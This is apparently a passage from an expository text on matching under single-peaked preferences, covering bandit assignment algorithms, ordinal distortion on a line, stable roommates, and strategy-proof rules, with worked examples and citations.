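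Suppose an agent's peak is item 3 and the upper limits on its scores for five items, in axis order, are 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75. The agent can't like item 1 more than item 2, so the score for item 1 can't exceed 0.6 either. Similarly, the score for item 5 can't exceed 0.7. The highest scores consistent with the evidence are therefore 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7.

For every agent, the algorithm, called Match-via-Maximal (MvM), starts at the peak and moves outwards, replacing each upper limit with the lowest one so far. The resulting table is single-peaked, and each entry is as high as it can be in any single-peaked table that has the same peaks and stays within the limits. MvM then runs SP-Matching on this table, uses the resulting assignment for one round, and updates the averages.

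To bound the regret, suppose every true score is within its margin. Every entry in the table is then at least the true score, so the chosen assignment's welfare, computed from the table, is at least V*. The platform can fall short of V* only by overestimating the pairs it chose, and it overestimates a pair with n trials by at most 2√(2 ln T / n).

These losses shrink as trials accumulate. Since 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is at most 2√n, a pair tried n times contributes a total loss of order √(n ln T). Each agent spreads T trials over K items, and the sum of the square roots of the trial counts is largest when every item gets T/K trials. That sum is K√(T/K) = √(TK), so the total regret over all U agents is of order U√(TK ln T).

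Apart from a logarithmic factor, this matches the lower bound for unknown peaks. However, MvM is given the peaks, and the lower bound for that case is smaller by a factor of √K or U, whichever is less. Ben-Porat and colleagues leave this gap open.

The method also works if the organiser has a short list of possible axes and peaks. It builds a table for each possibility and uses the assignment with the highest predicted welfare. Since the true axis and peaks are on the list, that assignment's predicted welfare is still at least V*.

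### When the axis is unknown

Without an axis, the platform can explore first and settle on one assignment later. The algorithm for this, Explore-then-Match-and-Commit or EMC, works as follows:

1. Give each item to all the agents for N rounds, and average the scores.
2. Use Extract-Order to find an axis on which the averages have only shallow valleys.
3. Fill in the valleys, run SP-Matching, and keep the resulting assignment for all remaining rounds.

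Exploring takes NK rounds and costs at most U in each. Afterwards, every average is very likely to be within ε = √(2 ln T / N) of the true score. Extract-Order guarantees a valley depth of at most 2Kε, so the repaired scores are within (2K + 1)ε of the truth. The platform may overestimate the items it assigns by this much and underestimate better ones by as much again, so it loses at most 2(2K + 1)ε per agent in each later round. Total regret is therefore at most about

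UKN + 2U(2K + 1)T√(2 ln T / N).

A larger N increases the first term and decreases the second. Setting N to about T^(2/3)(ln T)^(1/3) balances them and gives regret of order UKT^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

The guarantee is weak for moderate numbers of rounds. With 20 items and a million rounds, N is about 24,000, so the platform spends nearly half the rounds exploring. By then ε is about 0.034, and the bound on the error in the repaired scores is about 1.4, which is more than the whole range from 0 to 1. The actual errors may be much smaller than the proof guarantees.

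MvM's approach would give a better guarantee if the platform could use it without knowing the axis. But different axes allow different scores to be high, so there may be no single highest table. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that even for a fixed assignment, it is NP-hard to find the highest welfare the evidence allows, or to guarantee more than three quarters of it.

The proof uses Betweenness again. Each triple (a, b, c), which requires b to lie between a and c, becomes two agents, one assigned a and the other assigned c. The evidence shows that both agents score b close to 1, and that each scores the other's assigned item close to 0. It does not determine how they score their own assigned items.

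If b lies between a and c on the axis, both agents can score their assigned items 1, for a total of 2. If c lies between a and b, the agent assigned a must score it close to 0 to avoid a valley at c, so the total is only about 1. The same happens to the other agent if a lies between b and c. So the highest possible welfare shows how many triples an axis can satisfy. It is NP-hard to tell lists in which nearly all the triples can be satisfied from lists in which little more than half can. Welfare per triple is about 2 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, which gives the ratio of three quarters.

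This result rules out the obvious way to improve on EMC, but there may be other ways. Evidence from real trials need not resemble the cases in the proof, and an algorithm might not have to solve this problem at all. Whether an efficient algorithm can achieve regret of order √T without knowing the axis is still open.

The platform can avoid this difficulty by exploring until it has enough evidence to determine every agent's exact ranking. It can then find an axis and the peaks, and switch to MvM. If each agent's scores differ from one another by at least g, the regret is of order U(√(TK) + K/g²), up to logarithmic factors. If the rankings are still uncertain after KT^(2/3) rounds, the algorithm switches to EMC instead. With 20 items scored from 0 to 1, g can't exceed 1/19, so the proof guarantees that the rankings will be determined before this cutoff only if there are at least about 100 million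 rounds in total.

Preferences may be only nearly single-peaked. Let γ be the largest change to any score needed to make the true scores single-peaked. A version of EMC that searches for a suitable error bound then has extra regret of order γUKT. This grows in proportion to T, so more rounds don't reduce the average extra loss. The proof's upper bound on this loss is 4Kγ per agent per round, which is 0.8 for 20 items and a γ of only 0.01.

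### Simulations

Ben-Porat and colleagues tested both algorithms on ten random problems, each with 100 agents and 20 items, and ran each algorithm ten times per problem. They drew scores between 0.2 and 0.9 and arranged them around random peaks. Every item cost 1, and the budget covered ten items. They gave MvM the axis and the peaks, but gave EMC the items in random order.

If regret is proportional to a power of the number of rounds, a log-log plot of regret against rounds is a straight line whose slope is that power. The fitted slope for EMC was 0.694, slightly above the 0.667 in its T^(2/3) bound. For MvM, the slopes ranged from 0.388 to 0.434, below the 0.5 in its bound.

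EMC's slope is weak evidence about how well the algorithm recovers an axis, because it may reflect little more than the exploration schedule. The tests ran from 100,000 to a million rounds. With the theorem's value of N, the regret from exploring grows as T^(2/3)(ln T)^(1/3), which has a log-log slope of 0.693 over this range. In a test of 100,000 rounds, EMC would spend about 97,000 exploring.

MvM's low slopes are consistent with the lower bound, because that bound applies to the hardest scores for each number of rounds, while the simulations kept the scores fixed as the rounds went on. Ben-Porat and colleagues didn't compare either algorithm with one that ignores single-peakedness, so the results don't show how much the structure helps in practice.

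When each item can serve only one agent and all items cost the same, the best assignment is easy to find for any scores, so a standard bandit algorithm runs efficiently even without single-peaked preferences. Its regret is of order √(UKBT), up to logarithmic factors.

### Choosing from rankings alone

A housing office that assigns flats only once can't learn from trials. Suppose n agents and n items are points on a line, each agent gets one item, and an agent's cost is the distance to that item. The office sees only each agent's ranking of the items by distance, not the positions. These rankings are one-dimensional Euclidean.

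The distortion of a matching is the largest ratio of its total distance to the least possible total, over all positions that fit the rankings. The distortion of an algorithm is the largest distortion of any matching it produces, over all rankings. If an algorithm has distortion 3, the total distance of its matching is never more than three times what an organiser who knew the positions could achieve.

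An organiser who knew the positions could match the leftmost agent with the leftmost item, the next agent with the next item, and so on. If two agents held items in the opposite order, swapping the items would never increase the total distance or the longer of the two distances.

Rankings don't always reveal enough to find the matching with the smallest total distance. Suppose two flats are at 0 and 2 km, one tenant is at 0, and the other is just short of 1 km. Both tenants prefer the flat at 0. The best matching gives the flat at 2 km to the tenant near 1 km, for a total of about 1 km. Giving it to the tenant at 0 instead makes the total about 3 km. Because the tenants' rankings are identical, the office can't tell which of them is at 0. Whichever matching a deterministic algorithm chooses, the total could therefore be about three times the best, so no such algorithm can have a distortion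 below 3.

Choosing at random helps little when there are many agents. With n − 1 tenants at 0 and one near 1 km, some tenant gets the distant flat with probability at most 1/n, and that tenant may be the one who should have it. Filos-Ratsikas, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2025) show in *Optimal Metric Distortion for Matching on the Line* that this gives a lower bound of 3 − 2/n for randomised algorithms.

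### An algorithm with a distortion of 3

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues also give an algorithm, OrderMatch, that achieves 3. It recovers as much of the left-to-right order as the rankings reveal. Suppose flats A, B, C and D are at 0, 4, 7 and 20 km, and four tenants have these positions and rankings:

| | Position (hidden) | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenant 1 | 3 | B, A, C, D |
| Tenant 2 | 5 | B, C, A, D |
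| Tenant 3 | 6 | C, B, A, D |
| Tenant 4 | 8 | C, B, A, D |

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Take the items that somebody ranks first, and find the two at the ends of this group. They are the only ones that anyone can rank last within the group. Here the group is just B and C.
2. Choose one agent whose favourite is B and one whose favourite is C. Keep every item that the former prefers to C or the latter prefers to B, and choose the two agents so that as many items as possible are kept. Tenant 1 prefers A to C, so the algorithm keeps A, B and C. D is an outlier.
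3. Put the kept items in order along the line, and put the agents in the order of their favourites, breaking ties arbitrarily.
4. Match the kept items to the agents in this order, and give the outliers to whoever is left.

The rankings determine where A goes. If A were between B and C, tenant 3 would prefer A to B. If A were beyond C, tenant 1 would prefer C to A. Neither tenant does, so A must be on the other side of B, and the order is A, B, C or its reverse. D could be at either end, since everyone ranks it last.

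If the algorithm breaks ties by tenant number, tenants 1 to 4 get A, B, C and D. The total distance is 17 km, the least possible. If it breaks both ties the other way, the total is 21 km.

The choice of agents in step 2 matters. If the algorithm used tenant 2 instead of tenant 1, it would treat A as an outlier. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues construct a case in which choosing these agents arbitrarily raises the distortion to at least 7. Hastings and Richter (2026), in *Optimal Metric Distortion for Learning-Augmented Matching on the Line*, avoid the choice by keeping the two end items and every item that some agent prefers to at least one of them. They also prove that the outliers can go to any agents, as long as the algorithm matches everyone else in order.

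To see where the 3 comes from, compare the algorithm's matching with the best one. Suppose agent i gets the item that agent j has in the best matching, and both have the same favourite, g. The distance from i to this item is at most the distance from i to g, plus the distance from g to j, plus the distance from j to the item. Neither agent is closer to any item than to g, so

distance from i to new item ≤ (i's distance in the best matching) + 2 × (j's distance in the best matching).

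When we add this up over all agents, each agent appears once as i and once as j, so the total is at most 1 + 2 = 3 times the least possible.

The proof must also handle agents with different favourites. Swapping items shows that the total distance in the algorithm's matching is no more than in one where every mix-up either involves an outlier or is between agents with the same favourite. For outliers, one of the two end items can usually serve as g, because everyone prefers both ends to any outlier. The argument works for the sum of the k largest distances for every k, so taking k = 1 shows that the longest distance is also at most three times the least possible.

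OrderMatch isn't strategy-proof. In the example, tenant 4 gets D, which is 12 km away. If tenant 4 copies tenant 1's ranking, then tenants 1, 2 and 4 all report B as their favourite, and tenant 3 comes last in the order. With the same tie-breaking and the line read in the same direction, tenant 4 gets C, which is 1 km away, and tenant 3 gets D.

### What depends on real positions

Most of OrderMatch's steps would work for any single-peaked rankings. By contiguity, only two items in the group of favourites can be ranked last within it. The reasoning that placed A on the far side of B also used only the decline in preferences on either side of a peak. A profile can have several axes, but all of them put the kept items in the same order or its reverse.

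The guarantee depends on distances, however. Suppose two tenants both prefer the first of two flats, which would cause neither of them any inconvenience. The second flat would cause one of them an inconvenience of 1 and the other 100. These preferences are single-peaked, but the rankings don't show which tenant would be worse off in the second flat, so an algorithm may produce a total of 100 when 1 was possible. This can't happen when inconvenience is distance along a line, because both tenants would be located at the first flat and therefore equally far from the second.

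Positions also make it optimal to match agents and items from left to right. If agent i's favourite is to the left of agent j's, then i is to the left of the midpoint between those two items and j is to the right. Agents are therefore in the same order as their favourites. If two agents are matched to items in the opposite order, swapping the items can't increase the total distance, although such a swap can increase the total cost when costs are arbitrary single-peaked functions.

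Hastings and Richter show that a deterministic algorithm can't guarantee less than 3 even if it is given the exact positions of either all the agents or all the items. In the example with two flats, the flats' positions don't reveal which tenant lives near 1 km.

A suggested matching, such as one based on past assignments, is more useful. Hastings and Richter use it to decide who gets the outliers and to break ties between agents with the same favourite. Their algorithm's matching never has a greater total distance than the suggested one, and its distortion is at most 3 even if the suggestion is very bad.

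### Beyond the line

Distances along roads or between points on a map also obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. A set of points with such distances is called a metric space. Anari, Charikar and Ramakrishnan (2023), in *Distortion in metric matching with ordinal preferences*, proved that for metric spaces in general, the distortion an algorithm can guarantee must grow at least in proportion to log n, even if the algorithm is randomised.

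The proof places agents at the tips of a branching tree and items at the branching points. Every branch has one more agent than items, so at least one agent must be matched to an item outside it. In the best matching, a single agent can account for nearly all the total distance, but the rankings don't reveal which one. An algorithm therefore risks adding a long distance for a different agent at each of about log n levels. A line has no such branching, and its distortion stays at 3 however many agents there are.

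The best known algorithm for general metrics is still far from this lower bound. *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching* (Charikar, Haqi and colleagues, 2026) gives a randomised algorithm with a distortion of order n^0.79, the first whose distortion grows more slowly than n. Agents first choose their favourite remaining item in random order. The algorithm stops this process before the last few agents have chosen, because the last choices are the most likely to match agents with very distant items. It then completes the matching using groups of nearby agents and items.

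If agents choose items in turn, the total distance can be far above the minimum, even on a line. Suppose agents are at 1, 2, 4 and 8, and items are just to the left of 0 and at 2, 4 and 8. The best matching has a total distance of about 1. If the agents choose from left to right, the agent at 1 takes the item at 2, which is slightly closer than the one near 0. The agent at 2 then takes the item at 4, the agent at 4 takes the item at 8, and the agent at 8 gets the item near 0. The total is about 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15, and extending the example to n agents gives about 2^n − 1. This procedure is strategy-proof, unlike OrderMatch, but its distortion is exponential in n.

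Knowing the distances between items makes the general problem much easier. According to *Metric Facility Assignment with Partial Information* (2026), Anshelevich and Zhu proved in 2021 that the best possible distortion is then 3 in any metric space. As Anari and colleagues explain, the algorithm treats every agent as if they were at their favourite item and finds the best matching for those positions.

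On a line, rankings from both sides are enough to find the best matching exactly. Here the items are replaced by n more agents, and each side ranks the other by distance. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show how to recover the order of each side from the other side's rankings. For example, if an agent is to the left of everyone on the other side, that agent's ranking lists them from left to right. Once both orders are known and have been checked to run in the same direction, matching the agents from left to right minimizes the total distance.

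## Stable roommates on a line

Gale and Shapley's example of four students showed that roommates may have no stable matching. Irving writes out the students' rankings as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Student 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Student 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Student 4 | any | any | any |

Student 4's roommate is the first choice of one of the other two students and prefers that student to student 4, so the two of them block the matching. Chen cites experiments suggesting that a constant fraction of large roommates problems have no stable matching.

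Suppose students differ in when they go to bed, and each wants a roommate with a similar bedtime. The axis then orders the agents themselves. Preferences are narcissistic if each agent's peak is the agent's own place on the axis. Bartholdi and Trick proved in 1986 that if all agents have strict, narcissistic and single-peaked preferences over everyone in the pool, exactly one stable matching exists. The peak only marks an agent's position and doesn't mean that the agent would rather live alone, since the model has an even number of agents and everyone must have a roommate.

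The four students can't have such preferences. If each ranks themselves first, then among students 1, 2 and 3, student 1 puts 3 last, student 2 puts 1 last and student 3 puts 2 last. Whichever of the three is in the middle of the axis is therefore last for one of the other two, whose preferences have a valley there.

### Neighbours who choose each other

To prove the theorem, one finds a pair that every stable matching must contain, removes it, and repeats this with the remaining agents.

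By contiguity, an agent's favourite roommate is always next to them on the axis. The leftmost agent's favourite must be to their right, and the rightmost agent's must be to their left. So, going from left to right, there is a first agent whose favourite is to their left. The agent just before that one has a favourite to their right, so these two neighbours are each other's favourites.

Every stable matching must pair two agents who are each other's favourites, because otherwise they would block it. Once they are removed, the others still have narcissistic single-peaked preferences, since removing options from an axis can't create a valley. So two more agents are each other's favourites among those who remain, and every stable matching must pair them too. Every pair is forced in this way, so there is at most one stable matching.

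The matching built this way is also stable. Of any two agents in different pairs, the one who left earlier got their favourite among everyone still present, including the other agent, so the two don't block the matching.

Suppose six agents are at 0, 4, 5, 7, 13 and 15 on a line and prefer nearer roommates. One can find the pairs by starting with any agent and moving to that agent's favourite, then to that one's favourite, until two agents choose each other:

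1. From 0, the chain goes to 4 and then to 5, whose favourite is 4. Agents 4 and 5 pair up.
2. The search resumes at 0, whose favourite is now 7. Agent 7 is closer to 13 than to 0, so the chain goes on to 13 and then to 15, whose favourite is 13. Agents 13 and 15 pair up.
3. Only 7 and 0 are left, so they pair up.

For 2n agents, this takes at most 3n steps, because each agent joins the chain once and each of the n pairs leaves it once. If the organiser knows the axis, an agent's favourite is whichever of the two nearest remaining agents they prefer, so each step takes at most one comparison. Bartholdi and Trick therefore claimed a running time of O(n), which is less than the time needed to read everyone's rankings.

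That bound depends on being able to compare two candidates immediately, as positions on a line allow. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Roommates with Narcissistic, Single-Peaked, and Single-Crossing Preferences*, point out that if the input consists only of preference lists, the algorithm can take time of order n² even when the axis is known. The algorithm spends the extra time reading past people on an agent's list who have already left. For example, if a hundred agents form pairs nested inside one another and the innermost pair leaves first, each of the last two agents has 98 names to skip, and the total for all agents is 4,900. If the axis is unknown, finding it also takes O(n²) time, which is no faster than Irving's algorithm for arbitrary strict rankings.

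The theorem therefore saves little time in finding a stable matching, but it makes some harder problems trivial. With arbitrary strict rankings, there may be several stable matchings. Knuth gives an example with eight people and exactly three stable matchings. Chen reports that finding the stable matching with the best total rank is NP-hard for roommates. When no stable matching exists, finding a matching with as few blocking pairs as possible is also NP-hard. With narcissistic single-peaked preferences, the only stable matching solves both problems, since it has no stable rivals to compare on total rank and no blocking pairs.

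### What stability costs

The stable matching may not have the highest welfare. Suppose each agent's score falls by one point for each unit of distance to their roommate. The stable pairs in the example are 4–5, 13–15 and 0–7, with a total distance of 1 + 2 + 7 = 10. Pairing 0–4, 5–7 and 13–15 reduces the total to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. No pairing has a smaller total, because the gaps 0–4, 5–7 and 13–15 each have an odd number of agents to their left, so at least one pair must span each gap.

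Agents 4 and 5 block this better pairing because they are only 1 apart, while their roommates are 4 and 2 away, so both would rather room together. Compared with the stable matching, the better pairing would bring agents 0 and 7 closer to their roommates by 3 and 5 units, and move agents 4 and 5 further from theirs by 3 units and 1 unit.

The difference can be much larger. With agents at 0, 10, 19 and 29, the stable pairs are 10–19 and 0–29, with a total distance of 38, while pairing neighbours from left to right gives 20. Adding a copy of this group at 57, 67, 76 and 86 raises the totals to 132 and 40. Each time the whole group is copied in this way, the longest distance between roommates roughly triples but the least possible total only doubles, so the ratio of the stable total to the least possible total has no upper limit.

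The pairing with the highest welfare is also easy to find. Jack Edmonds gave a polynomial-time method in the 1960s that works for any scores, single-peaked or not. An organiser can therefore compute both pairings but has to choose between them when they differ.

### Single-crossing preferences

Bredereck and colleagues prove that there is also exactly one stable matching when preferences are narcissistic and single-crossing. According to Elkind and colleagues, one can find it in O(n²) time.

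For strict rankings of the whole pool, this follows from Bartholdi and Trick's theorem, because the agent order that makes the profile single-crossing is also an axis. Suppose agents i, j and k come in this order, and some agent v has a valley at j, ranking j below both i and k. If v comes before j, then v prefers k to j, j prefers itself to k, and k prefers itself to j. The preference between j and k switches twice, which single-crossing profiles don't allow. If v comes after j, the preference between i and j switches twice, because i prefers itself to j, j prefers itself to i, and v prefers i to j.

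The single-crossing condition covers fewer profiles. Suppose four agents have these rankings:

| | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Agent 2 | 2, 3, 4, 1 |
| Agent 3 | 3, 2, 1, 4 |
| Agent 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

These preferences are narcissistic and single-peaked on the axis 1, 2, 3, 4. But agents 1 and 3 prefer 1 to 4, while agents 2 and 4 prefer 4 to 1, so the preference between 1 and 4 switches three times along the axis. In any other order of the agents except the reverse, the preference between some other pair switches more than once.

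### Ties and missing names

The roommates problem with ties is NP-hard in general, but Bredereck and colleagues solve it in polynomial time when preferences are narcissistic and single-peaked and everyone ranks everyone else.

The pairing argument needs only a small change. An agent never prefers someone further away to the neighbour on the same side, so at least one neighbour is always among the agent's favourites. The procedure scans from left to right and stops at the first agent whose left neighbour is among their favourites. That neighbour must also have this agent among their favourites, because they either have nobody on their left or like that person less than this agent. Pairing the two is safe, because neither strictly prefers anyone who remains. Repeating this step always produces a stable matching, so deciding whether one exists is no longer a hard problem.

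The stable matching may no longer be unique, however. If four agents are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, then pairing 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 is stable, with a total distance of 2. Pairing 1 with 2 and 0 with 3 is also stable, with a total of 4. Agent 0 prefers 1 to 3, but agent 1 is equally happy with 0 and 2, so it has no reason to move. Elkind and colleagues report the same results for single-crossing preferences with ties.

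The situation changes if agents may leave people they would never accept off their lists. An agent's favourite need no longer be a neighbour on the axis, because the neighbours may be missing from the list, so the first step of the pairing argument fails. Suppose agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand in that order and have these lists:

| | First | Second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 1 |
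| Agent 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent 4 | 3 | 2 |

None of these lists has a valley. Agent 2's preference for 4 over 1 does not create one, because 4 and 1 are on opposite sides of 2. Still, no two agents are each other's favourites, because 1's favourite is 2, 2's is 4, 4's is 3 and 3's is 1.

This example still has stable matchings, such as 1–2 and 3–4. With five agents in a similar ring, there may be none:

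| | First | Second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Agent 5 | 4 | 2 |

These preferences are also single-peaked. With five agents, at least one must be unmatched. Another agent ranks the unmatched agent first, and the unmatched agent would accept them, so the two form a blocking pair.

This matters less when lists are strict, because Irving's algorithm still determines whether a stable matching exists. But Bredereck and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete when lists are incomplete and contain ties, even if preferences are narcissistic, single-peaked and single-crossing.

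Their proof is a reduction from Independent Set, a known NP-complete problem. The input is a network of points and lines, and the task is to decide whether there are h points of which no two share a line. One can build a reduction of this kind for single-peaked preferences from the following agents:

- Each point in the network has an agent and a private partner. The point's agent likes the private partner best, then the agents of any points joined to it by a line, and then the selectors.
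- There are h selectors, who are equally happy with every point's agent.
- There are h spares, who are equally happy with every private partner. A private partner is equally happy with their own point's agent and with any spare.
- Each selector also takes the part of agent 1 in their own ring of five, but prefers any point's agent to everyone in the ring.

A selector who doesn't live with a point's agent is left in a ring of five, where no matching is stable. So in any stable matching, the selectors live with the agents of h different points. No two of these points can share a line, because then their agents would prefer each other to their selectors.

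Conversely, suppose there are h points, no two of which share a line. We pair these points' agents with the selectors, and those agents' private partners with the spares. All the other points' agents get their private partners, and the four remaining members of each ring form the pairs 2–5 and 3–4. The agents paired with selectors prefer their private partners, but those partners are indifferent between them and the spares. No other pair blocks the matching either, so it is stable.

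All these lists fit on one axis if each private partner is placed just to the left of their point's agent. The rings follow, one after another, with the selector at the left end of each, and the spares can go anywhere. The construction needs both relaxations, because without gaps in the lists there would be no rings, and without ties the private partners might object to losing their points' agents.

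### When agents want someone different

Narcissism is a strong assumption. *Roommates with Convex Preferences* (Bade, 2025) allows each agent's peak to be anywhere on the axis. In its example, students range from quiet bookworms to party animals, and a shy student may want an outgoing roommate while a sociable one wants somebody studious. Agents also rank themselves, which now means ranking the option of living alone. Rankings are strict and single-peaked with this option included. Nobody has to accept a roommate they like less than living alone.

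Bade shows that such problems always have a stable matching, because they are two-sided markets. An agent's side depends on whether their favourite is to their right or left. An agent who most prefers to live alone can join either side, since they won't accept any roommate.

Suppose two agents both look right, meaning that each has a favourite roommate to their right. The agent further right is between the other agent and their own favourite, so with single-peaked preferences they would rather live alone than with the other agent. Two right-looking agents therefore never agree to live together, and neither do two left-looking agents. A blocking pair must also contain one agent of each kind, so a matching is stable for the roommates exactly when it is stable in the two-sided market between right-looking and left-looking agents. Deferred acceptance finds such a matching, and if the right-looking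 agents propose, each of them gets the best roommate they have in any stable matching.

Kim-Sau Chung had already proved in 2000 that stable matchings exist here, by showing that preferences of this kind have no odd rings. A ring is a cycle of agents who each prefer the next agent to the previous one and would rather live with either than alone. The result also follows from Bade's two sides, because the agents around a ring must alternate between the sides, so their number is even. The ring of five above doesn't alternate because agents 2, 3 and 4 each accept one person to their left and one to their right, whereas agents in Bade's model accept people only in the direction of their favourite.

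The option to live alone is essential. Without narcissism, Gale and Shapley's four students can have single-peaked preferences on the axis 1, 2, 3, 4:

| | Ranking, including living alone |
| --- | --- |
| Student 1 | 2, 3, 4, alone |
| Student 2 | 3, alone, 1, 4 |
| Student 3 | 1, 2, alone, 4 |
| Student 4 | 3, 2, 1, alone |

The first three students rank one another as before. If students may live alone, it is stable for 1 and 3 to share and for 2 and 4 to live alone. Student 1 would prefer to live with 2, but 2 would rather be alone. If everyone must have a roommate, student 2 can no longer refuse student 1, and again there is no stable matching. Bartholdi and Trick's theorem holds even when no one may live alone, but only because its agents are narcissistic.

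### Rules that reward honest reports

When agents report their own preferences, it matters whether lying pays. Bade proves that with four or more agents, no rule that always chooses a stable matching is strategy-proof, even if preferences are single-peaked. Suppose four agents have these rankings:

| | Ranking, including living alone |
| --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | 4, 3, 2, alone |
| Agent 2 | 3, 4, alone, 1 |
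| Agent 3 | 1, 2, alone, 4 |
| Agent 4 | 2, 1, 3, alone |

There are two stable matchings. In the first, agent 1 lives with agent 4 and agent 2 with agent 3, which gives agents 1 and 2 their favourites. In the second, agent 1 lives with agent 3 and agent 2 with agent 4, which gives agents 3 and 4 theirs. If the rule chooses the first matching, agent 4 can report the ranking 2, 3, alone, 1. Agent 4 then seems to prefer living alone to living with agent 1, so only the second matching is stable, and agent 4 gets agent 2. If the rule chooses the second matching, agent 2 can get agent 3 in the same way, by pretending to prefer living alone to living with agent 4.

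Bade therefore gives up stability and asks only for a Pareto-optimal matching in which nobody has a roommate they like less than living alone. This is possible with a strategy-proof rule called dating. All agents begin alone, and the rule gradually gives them better dates:

1. An agent is stuck if no remaining agent would form a pair with them that both would prefer to their current dates. Stuck agents leave with their current dates, or alone if they have none.
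2. If nobody is stuck, two neighbouring single agents who prefer each other to being alone start dating.
3. If a group of dating agents stands between two single agents who both want to join, the whole group changes partners to let them in. The left-hand partners, including the newcomer on the left, pair up in order with the right-hand partners, including the newcomer on the right.

In one of Bade's examples, agents 1 to 3 always prefer people further right, and agents 4 to 6 always prefer people further left. Agents 3 and 4 date first. When 2 and 5 join, the pairs become 2–4 and 3–5. When 1 and 6 join, the pairs become 1–4, 2–5 and 3–6. Everyone who changes partners gets someone they like better. Agents 3 and 4 now have their favourites, so they leave with their dates. Then 2 and 5 leave together.

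The result isn't stable, because agents 1 and 6 are each other's favourites. The only stable matching is 1–6, 2–5 and 3–4. It pairs agents 3 and 4 with each other, although each is the other's least preferred acceptable roommate, whereas dating gives both of them their favourites.

Lying doesn't help. Nobody's date ever gets worse, so an agent who pretends to be stuck only gives up the chance of a better date later. An agent who is stuck and pretends otherwise gains nothing, because they prefer their current date to everyone who would still accept them.

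Other rules besides dating have these three properties. For three agents, Bade gives one that favours pairs who are far apart. If agents 1 and 2 both like 3 best and 3 likes 1 best, dating pairs 2 with 3, while the other rule pairs 1 with 3. Aricanli (2026) also develops a rule with these properties in *Individually Rational Mechanisms for Convex Roommate Problems on Linear Orders*.

Without single-peakedness, no rule has all three properties, even with only three agents. Suppose agent 1 prefers 2 to 3, agent 2 prefers 3 to 1, agent 3 prefers 1 to 2, and all of them would rather live with anyone than alone. If agents 1 and 2 both claimed to accept only each other, a rule with these properties would have to pair them. If agent 1 reported honestly while agent 2 kept to that claim, the rule would still have to pair them, since otherwise agent 1, whose favourite is agent 2, could gain by lying.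 Agent 2 could therefore get agent 1 by lying, so when everyone reports honestly the rule must give agent 2 a roommate at least as good as agent 1. The same argument applies to the other two agents, because each is somebody's favourite. All three would then need a roommate, which is impossible because roommates live in pairs.

### When nobody may live alone

If everyone must have a roommate, four agents can form only three matchings. Each agent's roommate determines the whole matching, so the agents are in effect voting on three options. With unrestricted preferences, they can rank these options in any order, so by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, the only strategy-proof and Pareto-optimal rules are dictatorships.

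Root and Ahn (2020), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms*, prove a related result for any even number of agents, with the added requirement that no group can gain by misreporting together. With unrestricted preferences, the only Pareto-optimal rules that meet this requirement are sequential dictatorships, in which one agent picks a roommate, then another picks from those who remain, and so on.

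Single-peaked preferences allow a less one-sided rule. For four agents on an axis, Bade's rule starts from the matching 1–4 and 2–3, and changes to another matching only if all four agents prefer it. Agent 2 can't prefer both 1 and 4 to agent 3, who stands between them, because single-peaked preferences have no valleys. For the same reason, agent 3 can't prefer both 1 and 4 to agent 2. Agents 2 and 3 therefore each rule out at least one of the two alternative matchings, so no single agent can lie to switch the outcome from one alternative to the other. A lie can only block a change that the agent wants or allow one that the agent doesn't want.

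Michael Richter and Ariel Rubinstein also study the case in which nobody may live alone, in *Back to Fundamentals: Equilibrium in Abstract Economies*. They look for an equilibrium rather than a stable matching. A public ranking of the options, for example by prestige, replaces prices, and in equilibrium each agent prefers what they have to everything ranked lower. They call the equilibrium unrestricted if any public ranking is allowed. According to Bade, they show that roommates with single-peaked preferences may have no unrestricted equilibrium. They also show that neither stability nor equilibrium implies the other.

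Gale and Shapley's four students in the example above have no stable matching when they must all share, but the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 are an equilibrium if the public ranking is 3, 2, 1, 4. Student 2 would rather live with 3 than with 1, but 3 ranks higher than 1, so 2 cannot choose 3. Students 2 and 3 would still block this matching if they were free to approach each other.

In Bade's example of four agents with two stable matchings, no equilibrium exists. If 1 lives with 4 and 2 with 3, agent 3 prefers 1 to 2, so 1 must rank above 2. But agent 4 prefers 2 to 1, so 2 must also rank above 1. The other stable matching leads to the same contradiction in the ranking of agents 3 and 4. In the only remaining matching, 1 lives with 2 and 3 with 4. Agent 1 prefers 4 to 2, so 4 must rank above 2, but agent 3 prefers 2 to 4, so 2 must also rank above 4.

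## Two-sided markets and pairs who share a task

When men and women rank each other, deferred acceptance finds a stable matching whether or not preferences are single-peaked. Single-peakedness could still affect whether people report their preferences honestly and how hard it is to find a stable matching that is also large or fair.

### Why lying can pay

Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that with unrestricted preferences, no rule that always picks a stable matching is strategy-proof for both sides. Under deferred acceptance, only the side that receives proposals can gain by misreporting its preferences. *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability* (Mandal, 2023) proves that when the men propose, any group that misreports to the benefit of all its members contains only women, and no man ends up better off.

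Single-peaked preferences don't remove the problem. Künnemann, Moeller and colleagues (2015), in *Subquadratic Algorithms for Succinct Stable Matching*, give an example with three men and three women. All six have public positions on a line and private ideal points, and prefer partners closer to their ideal. This produces the following rankings:

| Man | Ranking of women | Woman | Ranking of men |
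| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 3, 2, 1 |

There are two stable matchings, and man 1 marries woman 3 in both. The men prefer the one in which man 2 marries woman 1 and man 3 marries woman 2. The women prefer the one in which man 2 marries woman 2 and man 3 marries woman 1.

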